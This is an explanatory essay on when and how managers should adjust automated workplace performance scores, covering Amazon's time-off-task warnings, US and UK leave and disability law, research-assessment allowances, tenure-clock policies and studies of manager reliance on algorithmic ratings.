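Under Amazon's "time off task" system, all four grounds come up in a single conversation between a manager and a worker. The system counts the time that a worker's scanner or workstation is inactive. The most detailed public description of it is Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines*, internal guidance for the JFK8 warehouse on Staten Island, New York. Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon's Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute* (2022) dates the procedure to 2019 and describes other files from the same warehouse, which Amazon's law firm had submitted to the federal labour board in a dispute over alleged retaliation.

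Managers set the tool to count any gap of at least five minutes. It allowed ten minutes for the meeting at the start of a shift and nothing for returning late from a break. The total led to these consequences:

| Time off task | Worker's record over the past 12 months | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 30–59 minutes | No earlier warning for it | First written warning |
| 30–59 minutes | First written warning | Final written warning |
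| 60–119 minutes in one day | Any | Final written warning |
| 30 minutes or more | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 2 hours or more in one day | Any | Dismissal |

A worker who lost half an hour of a ten-hour shift, or 5% of it, on three days in a year could lose her job.

A manager was supposed to review a worker's time off task before these consequences followed. Late in each shift, he identified the person with the most time off task, the "top offender" in the guidance. He then had to hold a "seek to understand" conversation to find out whether any "true barriers" justified deducting time from the total. The guidance gives the example of a problem with labour tracking, the system that records which job each person is doing. If he found a true barrier, he could move on to the worker with the next highest total. When the total pointed to a final warning or dismissal, someone from human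 resources joined the conversation in an office, and the worker wrote a statement. Human resources also had to approve every lesser warning before the manager delivered it, and he had to deliver it by the end of the worker's next shift.

The manager corrected the day's total by subtracting the excused minutes, and the warning showed the remainder. Changing a time code instead moves the hours from picking to training in the labour-tracking record, so every later calculation uses the new entry. A deduction that appears only in a disciplinary file prevents the warning but leaves the original entry in place, where it can lower the worker's average or mislead the next manager.

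The standard text of a JFK8 warning included the barriers the worker had described, a good feature that many override systems lack. Even when a manager enforced the flag, a reviewer could therefore see which explanation he had rejected and check it.

A template from March 2019, which Vice describes, shows how the sorting worked:

| Minutes | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Went to the first floor and was sent to the second | Counted |
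| 5 | Equipment fault, confirmed by an assistant | Excused |
| 10 | Toilet | Excused |
| 10 | Talking to a colleague | Counted |
| 11 | Did not remember | Counted |

The counted blocks add up to 36 minutes, enough for a first warning. That total includes 15 minutes the worker spent going to the wrong floor, which should count only if she misread her assignment. If somebody gave her the wrong assignment, the delay was outside her control, and the total should have been 21 minutes, too few for a warning. The conversation with a colleague raises a similar doubt, because it might have been a chat or a request for help, and the equipment fault was the only block with a witness.

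In a more serious case from 2019, the tool recorded three hours and 57 minutes off task in one day. Amazon accepted the worker's explanations for an hour and 12 minutes of that time, including 12 minutes for a workstation fault, and dismissed the worker for the remaining two hours and 45 minutes. The worker would have had to justify another 46 minutes to get below the two-hour limit. Amazon sometimes checked such accounts against video, and in one case the footage disproved what a worker had told the manager. Video can also confirm a true account, but it shows a worker's location more reliably than their reason for being there.

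### Dismissals, a pause and a new average

Many warnings still ended in dismissal under the procedure, although the available figures are incomplete. Amazon confirmed to Business Insider that about 300 workers left its Baltimore warehouse for reasons "related to productivity" between August 2017 and September 2018. The company said that such dismissals were falling and that supervisors could override the system. Vice obtained a list of 18 people whom Amazon dismissed from its JFK8 warehouse between 1 January and 25 February 2020 for spending more than two hours off task in a day.

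The Baltimore count covers productivity in general, while the JFK8 list covers a single rule. Neither includes the warnings that supervisors stopped, so they cannot show how much the power to override mattered. Amazon has said that less than 1% of its dismissals in 2019 were for time off task or slow work. That could still mean hundreds of dismissals, because a company with so many workers dismisses many people for other reasons.

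In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining workers for low speed and poor quality. According to the Senate committee, an internal Amazon team later noticed that managers had written people up more often for behaviour, attendance and safety during the pause. Managers may have been looking for other ways to discipline the same people. The pandemic could also have caused more absences and breaches of safety rules, and the totals alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

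That July, Amazon announced that it had ended all discipline over rates, according to *Amazon Warehouse Associates*, a notice to workers from the advocacy group Make the Road New York. Amazon would also no longer discipline anyone for time spent using the toilet, cleaning a workstation or keeping a safe distance from others. By October, JFK8 workers who were suing the company had alleged in a court filing that it brought the productivity policy back during one of the busiest sales weeks of the year and had already threatened at least one person with discipline. Amazon had not commented when Fox Business reported the allegation in *Amazon reinstates policy that penalizes workers for taking too many breaks*.

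In 2021 Dave Clark, then head of Amazon's consumer business, announced in *Update on our vision to be Earth's Best Employer* that the company would average time off task over a longer period, for "more signal and less noise". He wrote that the metric existed mainly to reveal problems with tools and only secondarily to identify underperforming workers. He listed legitimate reasons for a worker to be logged off, including a mechanical failure, an uneven flow of work and a conversation with a manager.

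Clark did not say how long the new period was. Suppose it was a five-day week. A worker who loses 100 minutes to a broken conveyor on Monday and five minutes on each other day averages 24 minutes. Under the old daily rule she faced a final warning, but her average is now below 30. A worker who spends 35 minutes every day helping new colleagues still averages 35. Averaging therefore protects people from occasional accidents, but those who regularly do unrecorded work still need a manager to correct the record.

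### What the Senate found, and the system in 2026

By 2024 Amazon had two measures. "Unknown idle time" covered periods when a worker was inactive, or had been logged off for at least 30 minutes in total, without a valid reason. "Time off task" began only when unknown idle time exceeded an hour in a shift. In 2020 the count had started after five minutes, so the new definition looks much more lenient.

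The Senate committee obtained a record that complicates this impression. On 22 December 2023, a worker accumulated 48 minutes of unknown idle time between 7:30 and 12:10. He explained that he had needed the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back, and issued a first written warning for the other 34. The warning came more than two years after the announcement about averaging, yet it concerned part of a single shift. Perhaps Amazon averaged time off task but not unknown idle time, though a warning for either could lead to dismissal.

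The manager's deduction also makes little sense as a correction. He accepted that the worker had gone to the toilet, but he excused only the walk and not the time spent there, even though the same reason applied to both. In two cases in the same file, more than ten days passed between the idle time and the conversation about the consequences. Few people could account for an 11-minute gap after that long, and some workers told the committee that they kept their own notes or ran a timer on their watches.

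Amazon disputed the committee's overall account, saying that it did not require workers to meet specific speeds or targets, had no "fixed quotas", and very rarely dismissed workers for being slow. The report calls the denial of quotas a word game. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a target that varies by site and week is not fixed, but a worker can still lose her job for missing it. The report is critical of Amazon and draws on 135 interviews, mostly with people who came forward themselves. Amazon supplied 285 documents in 18 months, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff. But the warning for 34 minutes comes from Amazon's own records, so it does not depend on anyone's memory.

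Amazon responded to the French regulator's 2023 fine by promising to raise the trigger for idle-time warnings from 10 minutes to 30, SecurityWeek reported. France's highest administrative court has since accepted the 10-minute trigger, partly because it applies only while a worker is assigned to one of four direct tasks, according to PPC Land. A picker whom the software has reassigned to training should therefore not set off a warning, but she can still set one off if a manager asks her to help a recruit and nobody records the change.

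In the United States, the 2024 definitions remain the best guide to the system in December 2026, and Amazon does not appear to have published newer thresholds. Some states now give workers a right to know the rules. California's 2021 law, described in Littler's *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*, requires certain warehouses to tell employees about quotas and the penalties for missing them, and Rhode Island is the latest state to adopt a similar law. New York passed warehouse-worker laws in 2022 and 2024. Its labour department began investigating practices at JFK8 in early November 2026, according to *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*, published by Open Society Foundations, which supports the union that campaigned for the investigation. The union's complaints centre on injuries, so the investigation may not reveal how managers now decide which minutes to excuse.

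## Caring duties, illness and personal crises

A picker's score can also fall for reasons that begin outside the warehouse. If a picker takes a week off to sit with a child in hospital, the employer should set a smaller target. If a picker with an arthritic knee comes in every day but cannot walk the aisles at the usual speed, the employer should look for a way to help. If a picker comes in the week after her mother's death and works with half her usual concentration, the employer should hold back her warning. A manager who treats these cases alike may treat a correction the picker is owed as a favour, or lower a standard when a different aisle would have solved the problem.

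### A smaller target for time away

Suppose the company expects 16,000 units a month over 160 hours. A picker takes 40 hours of protected leave, meaning leave that the law forbids her employer to hold against her. The employer should pro-rate the target, which means reducing it in proportion to the time she was properly absent:

$$16{,}000 \times \frac{160 - 40}{160} = 12{,}000$$

Suppose a warehouse picker is absent for part of the measurement period and picks 11,400 units. She scores 71% against the full target and gets a flag, but 95% against a target pro-rated for her absence. The pro-rated score describes her work correctly, since she picked 95 units an hour while she was there, against a target of 100.

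Pro-rating is therefore a corrective override, even though the cause is personal. The hours she worked are a fact about the work, and the absence record confirms them. Her manager needs to know that her leave was authorised, but not who was in hospital.

A score that divides units by logged hours adjusts for absence, provided that hours away from work aren't counted. Fixed monthly quotas, annual rankings and systems that log leave as idle time can penalize workers for being absent. The 2002 guidance on reasonable accommodation from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal discrimination law, gives the example of a company that dismisses any salesperson whose annual sales fall more than 25% below the median. The company dismisses a salesperson who took five months of disability leave, without allowing for her absence or considering her sales while she was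 working. The agency treats that dismissal as unlawful.

Reducing a target in proportion to time away can still be too harsh in jobs where results depend on earlier preparation. A sales representative who is away for two weeks returns to an empty diary, so her third week is slow as well. The employer can estimate this effect from the records of other people returning from holidays of the same length.

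A short working period also makes a score less reliable. If a picker's true average is on target, and her daily output varies independently and normally around it with a standard deviation of 20%, she will fall below 85% of target in about one full month in 2,500. When leave reduces her month to five working days, the chance rises to about 5%, and for a single day it is 23%. An employer should therefore set a minimum number of hours below which a pro-rated score triggers no action.

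### What American courts have said about leave

The Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA), the main American law on protected leave, gives eligible employees up to twelve weeks of unpaid leave a year for reasons that include their own serious illness or that of a child, spouse or parent. Employers may not count the leave against employees who take it.

In *Pagel v. TIN Inc* (2012), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this rule to performance targets. Jeff Pagel, a packaging salesman, missed days in the summer of 2006 for tests and treatment on a blocked heart artery. His manager told him in August that his sales were falling and that he made too few calls a day, and dismissed him in October. Pagel said that the manager had counted his treatment days in his daily averages. The manager had also criticised him for missing reporting deadlines on days when he was being treated.

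The judges held that the FMLA does not require an employer to relax its standards while an employee is at work, but can require it to adjust them so that the absence itself does not count against the employee. They cited an earlier case about a school bookkeeper whose employer expected her to do a full-time job while she was taking leave, then dismissed her for not doing it. Such a dismissal would make the right to take leave "illusory".

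TIN also had evidence that did not come from the disputed numbers. The manager had accompanied Pagel on a day of sales visits that went badly, and a lower court thought this was reason enough to fire him. The Seventh Circuit found it less convincing, because the manager had given Pagel one day to arrange the visits when doing so could take a week. A jury might conclude that the manager had set Pagel up to fail. A hurried second test may therefore not justify a decision that relied on a wrong score.

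The Seventh Circuit returned to the issue in 2024 in *Marianne Wayland v. OSF Healthcare System*. Wayland managed a training institute for a hospital group and took her leave as reduced hours. According to HR Dive's summary of the ruling, if protected leave took up 20% of her schedule, a jury could find that OSF broke the law by not adjusting its expectations about her workload. The two sides disagreed about how much approved leave she had taken, which shows why an employer needs a record of leave hours to calculate the adjustment.

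The judges sent both cases back for trial without finding either employer liable. They had to assume the employee's version of disputed facts, and an employer may still dismiss someone it would have dismissed without the leave. The principle is easy to apply when work is counted in units. *Employers must adjust employee performance standards to avoid penalizing employees*, a lawyer's post on the blog The Employer Handbook, halves a monthly quota of 100 widgets for someone who is away for half the month. When a manager like Wayland takes leave, somebody has to decide which fifth of the job to drop or hand over, preferably before the leave begins.

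### Working with less capacity

Pro-rating a target by hours worked does not help a picker with an arthritic knee, because she already works her full hours. In the United States, an employer may have to make a reasonable accommodation for a disabled employee, which is a change to the job or workplace that lets her do the work. The employer does not have to make a change that would cause it undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense.

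According to the EEOC's *Applying Performance and Conduct Standards to Employees with Disabilities*, an employer does not have to lower a disabled employee's production standard below that of others in the same job, but it may have to help her meet it. In one example, an investigator with a worsening disability struggles to complete 30 investigations a year while also training colleagues and writing for a newsletter. Her agency still requires 30 investigations but removes the training and newsletter duties, which are marginal to her job. A warehouse could likewise keep a picker's standard at 100 units an hour and move the picker to an aisle that requires less walking.

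The EEOC says that an employee may ask for an accommodation after her work is criticized, and the employer may not refuse just because she waited. But the employer does not have to withdraw a warning or raise a rating that her earlier performance justified. In one example, a federal employee asks for an accommodation when she is placed on a 60-day improvement plan. The supervisor postpones the plan, arranges the accommodation and then starts the 60 days, so that the employee has a fair chance to improve.

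Automated warnings can penalize employees before they have a chance to explain a poor score. A supervisor who notices a slow month usually talks to the employee before writing anything down, and the employee may mention a knee problem. If software issues a warning the next morning, she learns of the slow month and receives the penalty at the same time, and the employer has no legal duty to withdraw the penalty. A few days between the flag and the warning would give the supervisor time to talk to her first.

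Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires an employer to take reasonable steps when one of its rules or practices puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage, where "substantial" means only more than minor or trivial. A productivity target can be such a practice, so lowering it can be a reasonable adjustment if that would remove the disadvantage and the employer can manage the cost. The official code of practice gives the example of a worker on piece rates who needs extra breaks because of a disability. It may be reasonable for the employer to pay her average hourly rate during those breaks.

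The duty does not require British employers to relax every absence threshold that puts a disabled employee at a disadvantage. In *Griffiths v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2015), a civil servant with a fatigue condition received a warning after more than 60 days off sick. She wanted her employer to withdraw it and to allow her 12 extra days of absence before the next one. The Court of Appeal agreed that the absence policy put her at a disadvantage because of her disability, so the duty applied, but it upheld the tribunal's finding that the employer did not have to take either step.

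These rules give less protection to workers who care for someone else. American disability law does not require an employer to change a parent's job because her child is disabled. If she qualifies for FMLA leave, though, she can take it a few hours at a time, and each hour reduces her target. If she stays at work but keeps stepping away to answer calls from a nurse, her target stays the same, even though her output may fall by as much as if she had taken leave.

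### Suspending a warning after a death

The bereaved picker's 82% score was accurate, a short bereavement is not a disability, and American federal law gives employees no general right to bereavement leave. The case for stopping her warning rests on its purpose, which is to let a worker know that her performance is unacceptable and give her a reason to improve. This picker already knows why she was slow, and no penalty will speed up her recovery.

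An override that excuses low scores during a personal crisis needs an end date. If the manager says "no warnings for three weeks", the employee knows how long the override will last. "Take the time you need" sounds kinder, but she doesn't know when it will end, and the manager can end it on a bad day. After the three weeks, the manager can extend the period, offer leave, or treat the problem as a health condition that may need an accommodation.

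The excuse also has to cover every consequence based on the score. Suppose she scores 70%, 78%, 92% and 94% over four weeks, and the manager stops the warnings for the first two. Her average for the month is 83.5%, which is below the 85% threshold, so a monthly rule would trigger discipline for the weeks he had excused. The employer should leave the excused weeks out of any calculation used for discipline, which gives her 93%. It can keep the true figures for planning shifts.

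### Mercy or a published table

If each manager decides how much allowance to make for a bereavement or an illness, he can fit it to the person. He can also give three weeks to a picker he likes and only one to a picker he dislikes, and both have to tell him about their private lives to get anything. A published table of allowances, or tariff, treats them alike, but it cannot cover every situation in advance.

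British universities have combined fixed rules with case-by-case judgment on a large scale. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national exercise, grades research and determines how much public money each university receives. In 2014 a university normally submitted four publications or other outputs for each researcher it entered. Researchers with defined circumstances, such as maternity leave, could submit fewer without penalty, according to a fixed table. Complex cases, such as disability or chronic illness, went to an expert panel.

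The 2021 exercise kept the table but changed the target. Each department now had to submit an average of 2.5 outputs per full-time researcher, including at least one from each researcher. Imperial College London's *Reductions for staff circumstances* reproduces the rules. The right-hand column below has been added for comparison and shows the reduction that strict pro-rating would give over the 79-month assessment period.

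| Circumstance | Reduction in outputs | Strict pro-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Career break or secondment under 12 months | 0 | Less than 0.38 |
| 12 months to under 28 | 0.5 | 0.38 to 0.89 |
| 28 months to under 46 | 1 | 0.89 to 1.46 |
| 46 months or more | 1.5 | 1.46 or more |
| Each maternity or adoption leave, whatever its length | 0.5 | 0.38 for a full year |

The tariff for career breaks is roughly proportional to time away but rises in steps, so someone away for 11 months gets no reduction, while someone away for 12 months gets a reduction of half an output. It is more generous to new parents because the funding bodies judged that a new child disrupts research beyond the leave itself. Their reduction of half an output corresponds to almost 16 months of absence, longer than most parents are away. It therefore covers both absence and reduced capacity, without requiring parents to describe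 how caring for the child affected their work.

For circumstances outside the table, the university had to estimate how many months of work the person had in effect lost, then read the reduction off the table. According to REF 2021's interim report (2020), two members of the national panel assessed each request independently after practising on shared examples, and the chair decided when they disagreed.

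The panel rarely refused a request. In March 2020 it approved 98% of 4,099 individual cases and 88% of 461 requests to reduce a department's total. It was stricter with 179 requests to let a researcher submit nothing at all, approving 83% and asking for more information on about a third. A year later, after universities had read its feedback, the three rates were 99%, 100% and 97%, according to REF 2021's *Equality and Diversity Advisory Panel final report* (2022). The panel's early requests for information, and its decisions to cut some claims to a lower tariff, suggest that approval was high because applicants understood the rules, not because the panel approved requests without scrutiny. Universities had also screened the cases before submitting them.

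Researchers were much happier with the table than with judgement. The University and College Union surveyed academics in mid-2013, while universities were choosing whom to enter for the 2014 exercise. Among people who had asked to submit fewer outputs, UCU's *The Research Excellence Framework (REF)* (2013) found the following:

| Type of request | Number | Satisfied with its handling | Dissatisfied |
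|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly defined circumstances | 1,078 | 64% | 15% |
| Complex circumstances | 318 | 35% | 40% |

The union opposed the REF, and about 7,000 of the more than 46,000 people it invited replied, so critics may have been more likely to reply. That would lower overall satisfaction but wouldn't obviously explain the gap between the two rows. However, complex cases are harder to decide well under any system, and people who lose a judgement call have more to dispute than people who miss a cut-off date. Disabled respondents depended on judgement most. Nearly half of their requests were complex, compared with 23% of all requests.

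The process was also slow, partly because of the pandemic. Universities submitted their 2020 requests in early March and received the panel's feedback in September. That delay is manageable for an academic working to a seven-year deadline, but a picker may be due a warning at the end of her next shift. An employer that copies the model should therefore suspend the warning as soon as she makes a request and decide the case afterwards.

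The process was expensive, and several universities told the panel that the administrative cost outweighed the benefits. The panel wanted to simplify the process in future but not abolish it. *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published*, from UKRI, the national research funding agency, lists "simplifying or removing" the process among several changes that could together save nearly £100 million.

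### When everyone gets the same allowance

An employer could avoid judging individual cases by giving the same allowance to everyone in a broad group. American universities did this with tenure, the permanent post that an assistant professor must earn within a fixed number of years. Many let a new mother stop this "tenure clock" for a year. Some later extended the policy to fathers, and others covered both parents from the start. The University of California included fathers partly because women had been reluctant to use a policy reserved for them.

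Antecol, Bedard and Stearns (2018), in *Equal but Inequitable*, studied everyone hired as an assistant professor by the top 50 economics departments between 1980 and 2005. They found the professors' names in old course catalogues and traced their careers from their CVs. They also asked each university when it began letting new parents stop the tenure clock, so that they could compare people hired before and after the change. Under a policy open to both sexes, men became 17 percentage points more likely to get tenure in their first job and women 19 points less likely, according to *Equal opportunities?* (2018), the American Economic Association's interview with Bedard.

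Economists win tenure largely by publishing in a few leading journals, which reject most papers. The explanation that fits the data is that men tried those journals first because they knew they could get an extra year if they became fathers. By their third or fourth year, men were publishing more in them. Women did not gain in the same way, perhaps because new mothers spent more of the extra year on the baby.

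These effects are very large. Justin Wolfers, writing in the New York Times about the 2016 working paper, put the tenure rate before the policies at a little under 30% for both sexes, so a fall of 19 points would remove most of a woman's chance. Bedard said the size surprised her. Top departments hired few women in those years, so the estimate for women is less certain, and universities chose when to adopt a policy. The study also found no effect on whether men or women eventually got tenure somewhere. Most moves were to less prestigious universities, so the policies seem to have changed where people made their careers. Bedard declined to recommend a return to policies for women only, partly because she and her colleagues had studied a single discipline.

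For performance scores, the risk depends on whether workers compete with one another. Suppose a warehouse lowers its target of 100 units an hour by 10% for every new parent. A father who sleeps through the night picks 96 units an hour and scores 107%, while a mother who does not picks 80 and scores 89%. If the warehouse warns anyone who scores below 85%, the allowance spares her a warning, and his higher score does not affect her. If it instead disciplines its slowest 5%, and most of her colleagues are also new parents, the allowance raises their scores too and leaves her at the bottom. Bedard suggested looking at help that costs the employer something, such as reduced teaching. The warehouse equivalent is paid time off, because someone who doesn't need help gains less from it than from a lower target.

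Facebook went further in March 2020, as the pandemic was closing schools. It told employees that everyone would be rated "exceeds expectations" for the first half of the year and receive the matching bonus. Nobody had to explain what was happening at home. But the company's scale had higher grades, so its best performers got less than they might have earned. By that August, according to the New York Times, some employees without children were complaining that people who had worked more should be paid more. More than 2,000 voted to ask Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, what the company would do for non-parents. Much of their anger concerned the extra paid leave that carers had received, so the episode is weak evidence about the uniform rating itself. The rating was defensible as an emergency measure because the disruption was widespread and the company could not have judged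 tens of thousands of cases, but neither reason applies to a single bereavement in a warehouse.

### Colleagues who carry the load

When a manager excuses a bereaved picker's low score, a colleague who scored 82% without such a reason still gets a warning, even though he may have packed the orders she didn't get to. He has a reasonable complaint if the employer excuses only the troubles that managers find sympathetic, but a much weaker one if the rule would cover him too. For example, an allowance for "caring for a close relative" would cover a man with no children who is looking after his dying father, while an allowance for parents would not.

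When a manager lowers the target of someone on leave, the employer decides whether colleagues must make up the difference. For example, a team of eight pickers has a combined monthly target of 128,000 units. One of them takes 40 hours of leave, and the manager cuts her target by 4,000 units. If the team's target stays at 128,000, her seven colleagues must each pick an extra 571 units, or 3.6% more. The manager also has a reason to discourage her leave, because it hurts his own results. Cutting the team's target to 124,000, or paying somebody to cover the missing hours, removes both problems.

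The 2021 research assessment worked at this level, since any reduction applied to the department's total. The panel tended to allow a reduction if at least 15% of a department's staff had declared circumstances, and to refuse one if 10% or fewer had. Where too few staff were affected, their colleagues were supposed to absorb the shortfall. That was easier for them than it would be for pickers, because departments could choose freely among everyone's outputs once each researcher had supplied one.

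In 2021 the scheme's assessors rated the outputs of staff with declared circumstances as highly as everyone else's, which is some evidence that reducing some people's quotas doesn't lower standards. The evidence is limited because most of those staff qualified as early-career researchers rather than through illness or family leave, and universities chose which outputs to submit. But it does count against the suspicion that a reduced quota attracts people who do poor work.

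### What it costs to tell

A worker who asks to be excused has to give the reason, and disclosing it may hurt her more than the warning would. The best-known evidence concerns mothers. In *Getting a Job* (2007), Shelley Correll, Stephen Benard and In Paik gave 192 American students the files of two equally qualified applicants, one of them a parent. The students recommended 84% of the childless women but only 47% of the mothers, and proposed to pay the mothers about $11,000 a year less. They also allowed mothers fewer late arrivals. Fathers suffered no such penalty. The researchers then sent applications to 638 employers, who called back 6.6% of the childless women and 3.1% of the mothers.

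The experiments are almost 20 years old and concern hiring strangers, so their results may not apply to a manager scoring an employee of five years. The finding on lateness is the most relevant to overrides because it concerns how lenient people are about the same lapse. If a mother cites her children to explain a low score, her manager may judge her more strictly because she has drawn attention to being a mother.

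*Is the Clock Still Ticking?* (2013) followed professors at one university who had stopped the tenure clock. Those who did so for family reasons later earned less than their publication records would predict, but they were no less likely to be promoted. Managers may have read the request as a sign of low commitment. Promotion went through a centralised review, whereas pay decisions left more room for such impressions.

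People are reluctant to disclose personal circumstances when they get little in return. In the 2014 research assessment, where a declaration reduced the researcher's own quota, 29% of the staff whom universities submitted had declared circumstances. In 2021 only about 15% of staff declared any, and 6% had theirs included in a submission. The fall was partly because part-time work no longer counted as a circumstance and each person needed fewer outputs. But the benefit also now went to the department, and many researchers could not see what they would gain. Some were upset that they had revealed highly sensitive matters that their university then did not use.

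Employers can avoid much of this by using records they already hold. Payroll has the dates of leave, so software can pro-rate a target without anyone asking for it. In 2020 the research assessment's panel wrongly objected when universities used personnel files to identify early-career staff, because it wanted every declaration to be voluntary. Most universities then complained that staff had to declare a fact already on record, and in 2022 the panel recommended using the records. Voluntary declaration still makes sense for illness and bereavement, because workers should choose whether to disclose them.

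When illness, caring duties or a personal crisis affects a picker's score, it helps if she can speak to someone other than the manager who rates her. A personnel officer can tell the manager to issue no warnings before 1 March without telling him why, though the employer then has to decide where to store the reason. This also makes it harder for the manager to excuse only his friends. The drawback is that the officer making the decision does not know the picker or her work.

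### How much proof to ask for

Some people will lie to escape a warning, and an employer that asks for no evidence will sometimes believe them. The damage depends on how much the employer concedes. A false story about a bereavement delays one warning by a few weeks, and the low score stays on file. Suppose that warning a grieving worker does three times as much harm as letting off a liar. By the break-even rule for overrides, believing people is then the better policy as long as more than a quarter of them are telling the truth. Demanding a death certificate would catch a few liars, but some honest people would say nothing and take the warning rather than produce the certificate.

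The University of Portsmouth's *Declaring personal circumstances for REF 2021* (2019) asked for no evidence of medical circumstances but required dates for career breaks and family leave. This was a sensible distinction, because dates are easy to check and reveal little. The national panel did not verify personal accounts either, though it could mark a doubtful case for audit.

A lasting change justifies asking for more evidence than a temporary one. Before redesigning a job or permanently lowering a target, an employer can reasonably ask a doctor what the worker can and cannot do, and the EEOC allows it to seek medical documents when somebody requests an accommodation. It seldom needs the worker's full medical history. For a picker with an arthritic knee, a doctor's note that she should not walk more than a mile per shift is more useful than a scan of the joint.

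The evidence should also explain the effect on the person's work, which applicants often leave out. The research panel sent back requests in which some universities said only that a person had "circumstances equating to 53 months absence". It accepted divorce or legal proceedings only if the university explained how they had harmed the researcher's wellbeing and therefore her work. The strongest cases gave the dates, the effect and the calculation, and left out unnecessary sensitive details. A picker could meet the same standard in two sentences: "My mother died last Thursday and I'm not sleeping. I'd like two weeks without warnings."

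## Choosing, sizing and recording an adjustment

A manager who accepts that a picker's score is wrong, or that warning her would be unfair, must still decide what to change and by how much. The table lists his options, starting with the one that leaves least to his judgement.

| Adjustment | When it fits | What later calculations use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the data | A logged entry is false and somebody can establish the true one | The true entry |
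| Change the target | The data are right, but the standard did not suit the hours or tasks | The same output, measured against a different standard |
| Change the weights | The score combines several measures in proportions that do not suit the job | A new score for everyone in that job |
| Change the rating | The score is wrong, but no correction to the data or formula would fix it | A figure that no formula produced |
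| Stop the consequence | The score is right, but the penalty would be unfair | The original score |

The manager should use the highest row that fits his reason, because higher rows give a reviewer more to check. A reviewer can check how long a scanner was down against a repair ticket, but has no document to confirm that a week deserved a 90. Stopping the consequence comes last because it involves no claim about the work, although a published table of allowances would leave the manager much less freedom.

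### What each adjustment does later

The main risk in correcting data is counting the same fault twice. Suppose the picker's scanner fails for two hours, but she carries on with a paper list and picks another 150 units. The manager can add those units, which gives 3,430 out of 4,000 (85.8%), or remove the two hours, which gives 3,280 out of 3,800 (86.3%). Adding the units is better because it counts what she did in that time. If he does both, she scores 90.3%, because he has credited the work and removed the hours it took.

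Changing a target, whether by pro-rating it for leave or allowing for bulky goods, can affect rewards as well as warnings. A worker who picks 95 units an hour against a target of 90 scores 105.6%, while a colleague who picks 99 against the usual 100 scores 99%. If everyone above 100% gets a bonus, only she gets one. That is fair if her aisle was harder, but a manager who chose 90 only to spare her a warning has also given her a bonus, perhaps without noticing. A changed target also needs an end date, or it will still apply when she returns to the ordinary aisles.

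New weights affect everyone whose score depends on them. Suppose the warehouse combines speed with a quality score based on picking errors, and speed counts for 90% of the total. The threshold is still 85%.

| | Speed | Quality | Speed counts for 90% | Speed counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picker | 82 | 98 | 83.6 | 85.2 |
| Colleague | 87 | 75 | 85.8 | 84.6 |

Reducing the weight on speed clears the picker and flags her colleague. The manager could apply the new weights to the picker alone, but then the two scores would measure different things, and ranking them would make no sense. Weights should therefore be the same for everyone in a job, and the employer should set them before the period begins. Managers can still help to choose them. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research in which forecasters who could choose a model and its settings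 were more satisfied and made fewer adjustments afterwards. They did not always choose the best model, but they were often good at avoiding the worst ones.

Replacing a rating makes sense when software misjudges something that a person can judge directly. Suppose call-centre software gives an agent 40 out of 100 for a call with a customer who was furious about a late refund. The manager listens to the recording, decides that the agent handled it well and enters 70. The data was accurate, and one call is no reason to change the formula. But if the supplier later updates the software and rescores old calls, the 40 may return unless the system protects the manager's entry. If the supplier trains the next version on managers' ratings, the 70 also becomes a training example, which is useful only if the manager was right.

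When a manager stops a warning but leaves the score on file, later readers may give the score more weight than the explanation beside it. *Differential Weighting of Objective Versus Subjective Measures in Performance Evaluation* (Dai, Kuang and Tang, 2018) found that objective measures influenced evaluations more than subjective ones. A note to disregard the 82% score may therefore do little for a picker who applies for promotion. It is safer to leave the excused week out of promotion figures as well as disciplinary ones.

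### How large the change should be

Managers should base the size of an adjustment on the evidence, not on whether it moves the score past the threshold. If the log shows that the scanner failed for 50 minutes, the correction raises the picker's score from 82% to 83.7%, which is still below the threshold. The manager should still make the correction, because it affects the picker's monthly average, and then decide separately whether there is a reason to stop the warning.

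Sometimes the evidence gives only a range for the time lost. Suppose the picker reported the fault at noon and the scanner's last scan was at ten, but she cannot remember when she last tried to use it. A colleague is sure that it had stopped working by eleven. She lost between one and two hours, so her true score is between 84.1% and 86.3%, and the threshold falls within that range. The manager can enter the midpoint, an hour and a half, which gives 85.2%, and record the range beside it.

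Whether to warn her then depends on how much harm each mistake would do. She clears the threshold if she lost more than about an hour and 25 minutes, which has a 59% chance if every length between one and two hours is equally likely. Under the break-even rule for overrides, the manager should stop the warning if an undeserved warning and an undeserved reprieve are equally harmful, because the chance then has to exceed only 50%. He should let the warning stand if an undeserved reprieve is twice as harmful, because the chance would then have to exceed 67%.

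### Why managers resist low ratings

Managers are less willing to accept software's advice when it recommends a low rating. Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys tested this in *Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell*, an experiment that The Accounting Review published online in January 2026. UNSW BusinessThink, published by the business school where Cheng and Humphreys work, describes the experiment in *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*

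The researchers asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee. An algorithm turned customer feedback into a customer relationship score and recommended a rating, which the managers could use or ignore. The researchers randomly assigned each manager a high or low recommendation and a level of control over the algorithm. Some managers could change nothing, some could adjust the final score, and some could change the weights the algorithm gave to different parts of the feedback.

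About 60% of managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, but only 42% did when it recommended a low one. Letting them adjust the final score did not make them more willing to use a low rating. Letting them change the weights raised use of the low rating to 63%, which closed the gap.

*Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, the abstract of an earlier conference version, gives two explanations for these figures. Managers avoided low ratings because they wanted to protect their relationship with the employee, and changing the weights helped because it made them feel they understood the calculation. A manager who dislikes a low score wants to know where it came from. He can find out which part of the feedback is pulling the score down by moving weight from one part to another, but not by replacing the score with a higher one. UNSW BusinessThink adds that neither the time managers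 spent experimenting nor their sense of autonomy explained the effect. When the rating was high, the type of control made no difference, presumably because few people investigate a result they like.

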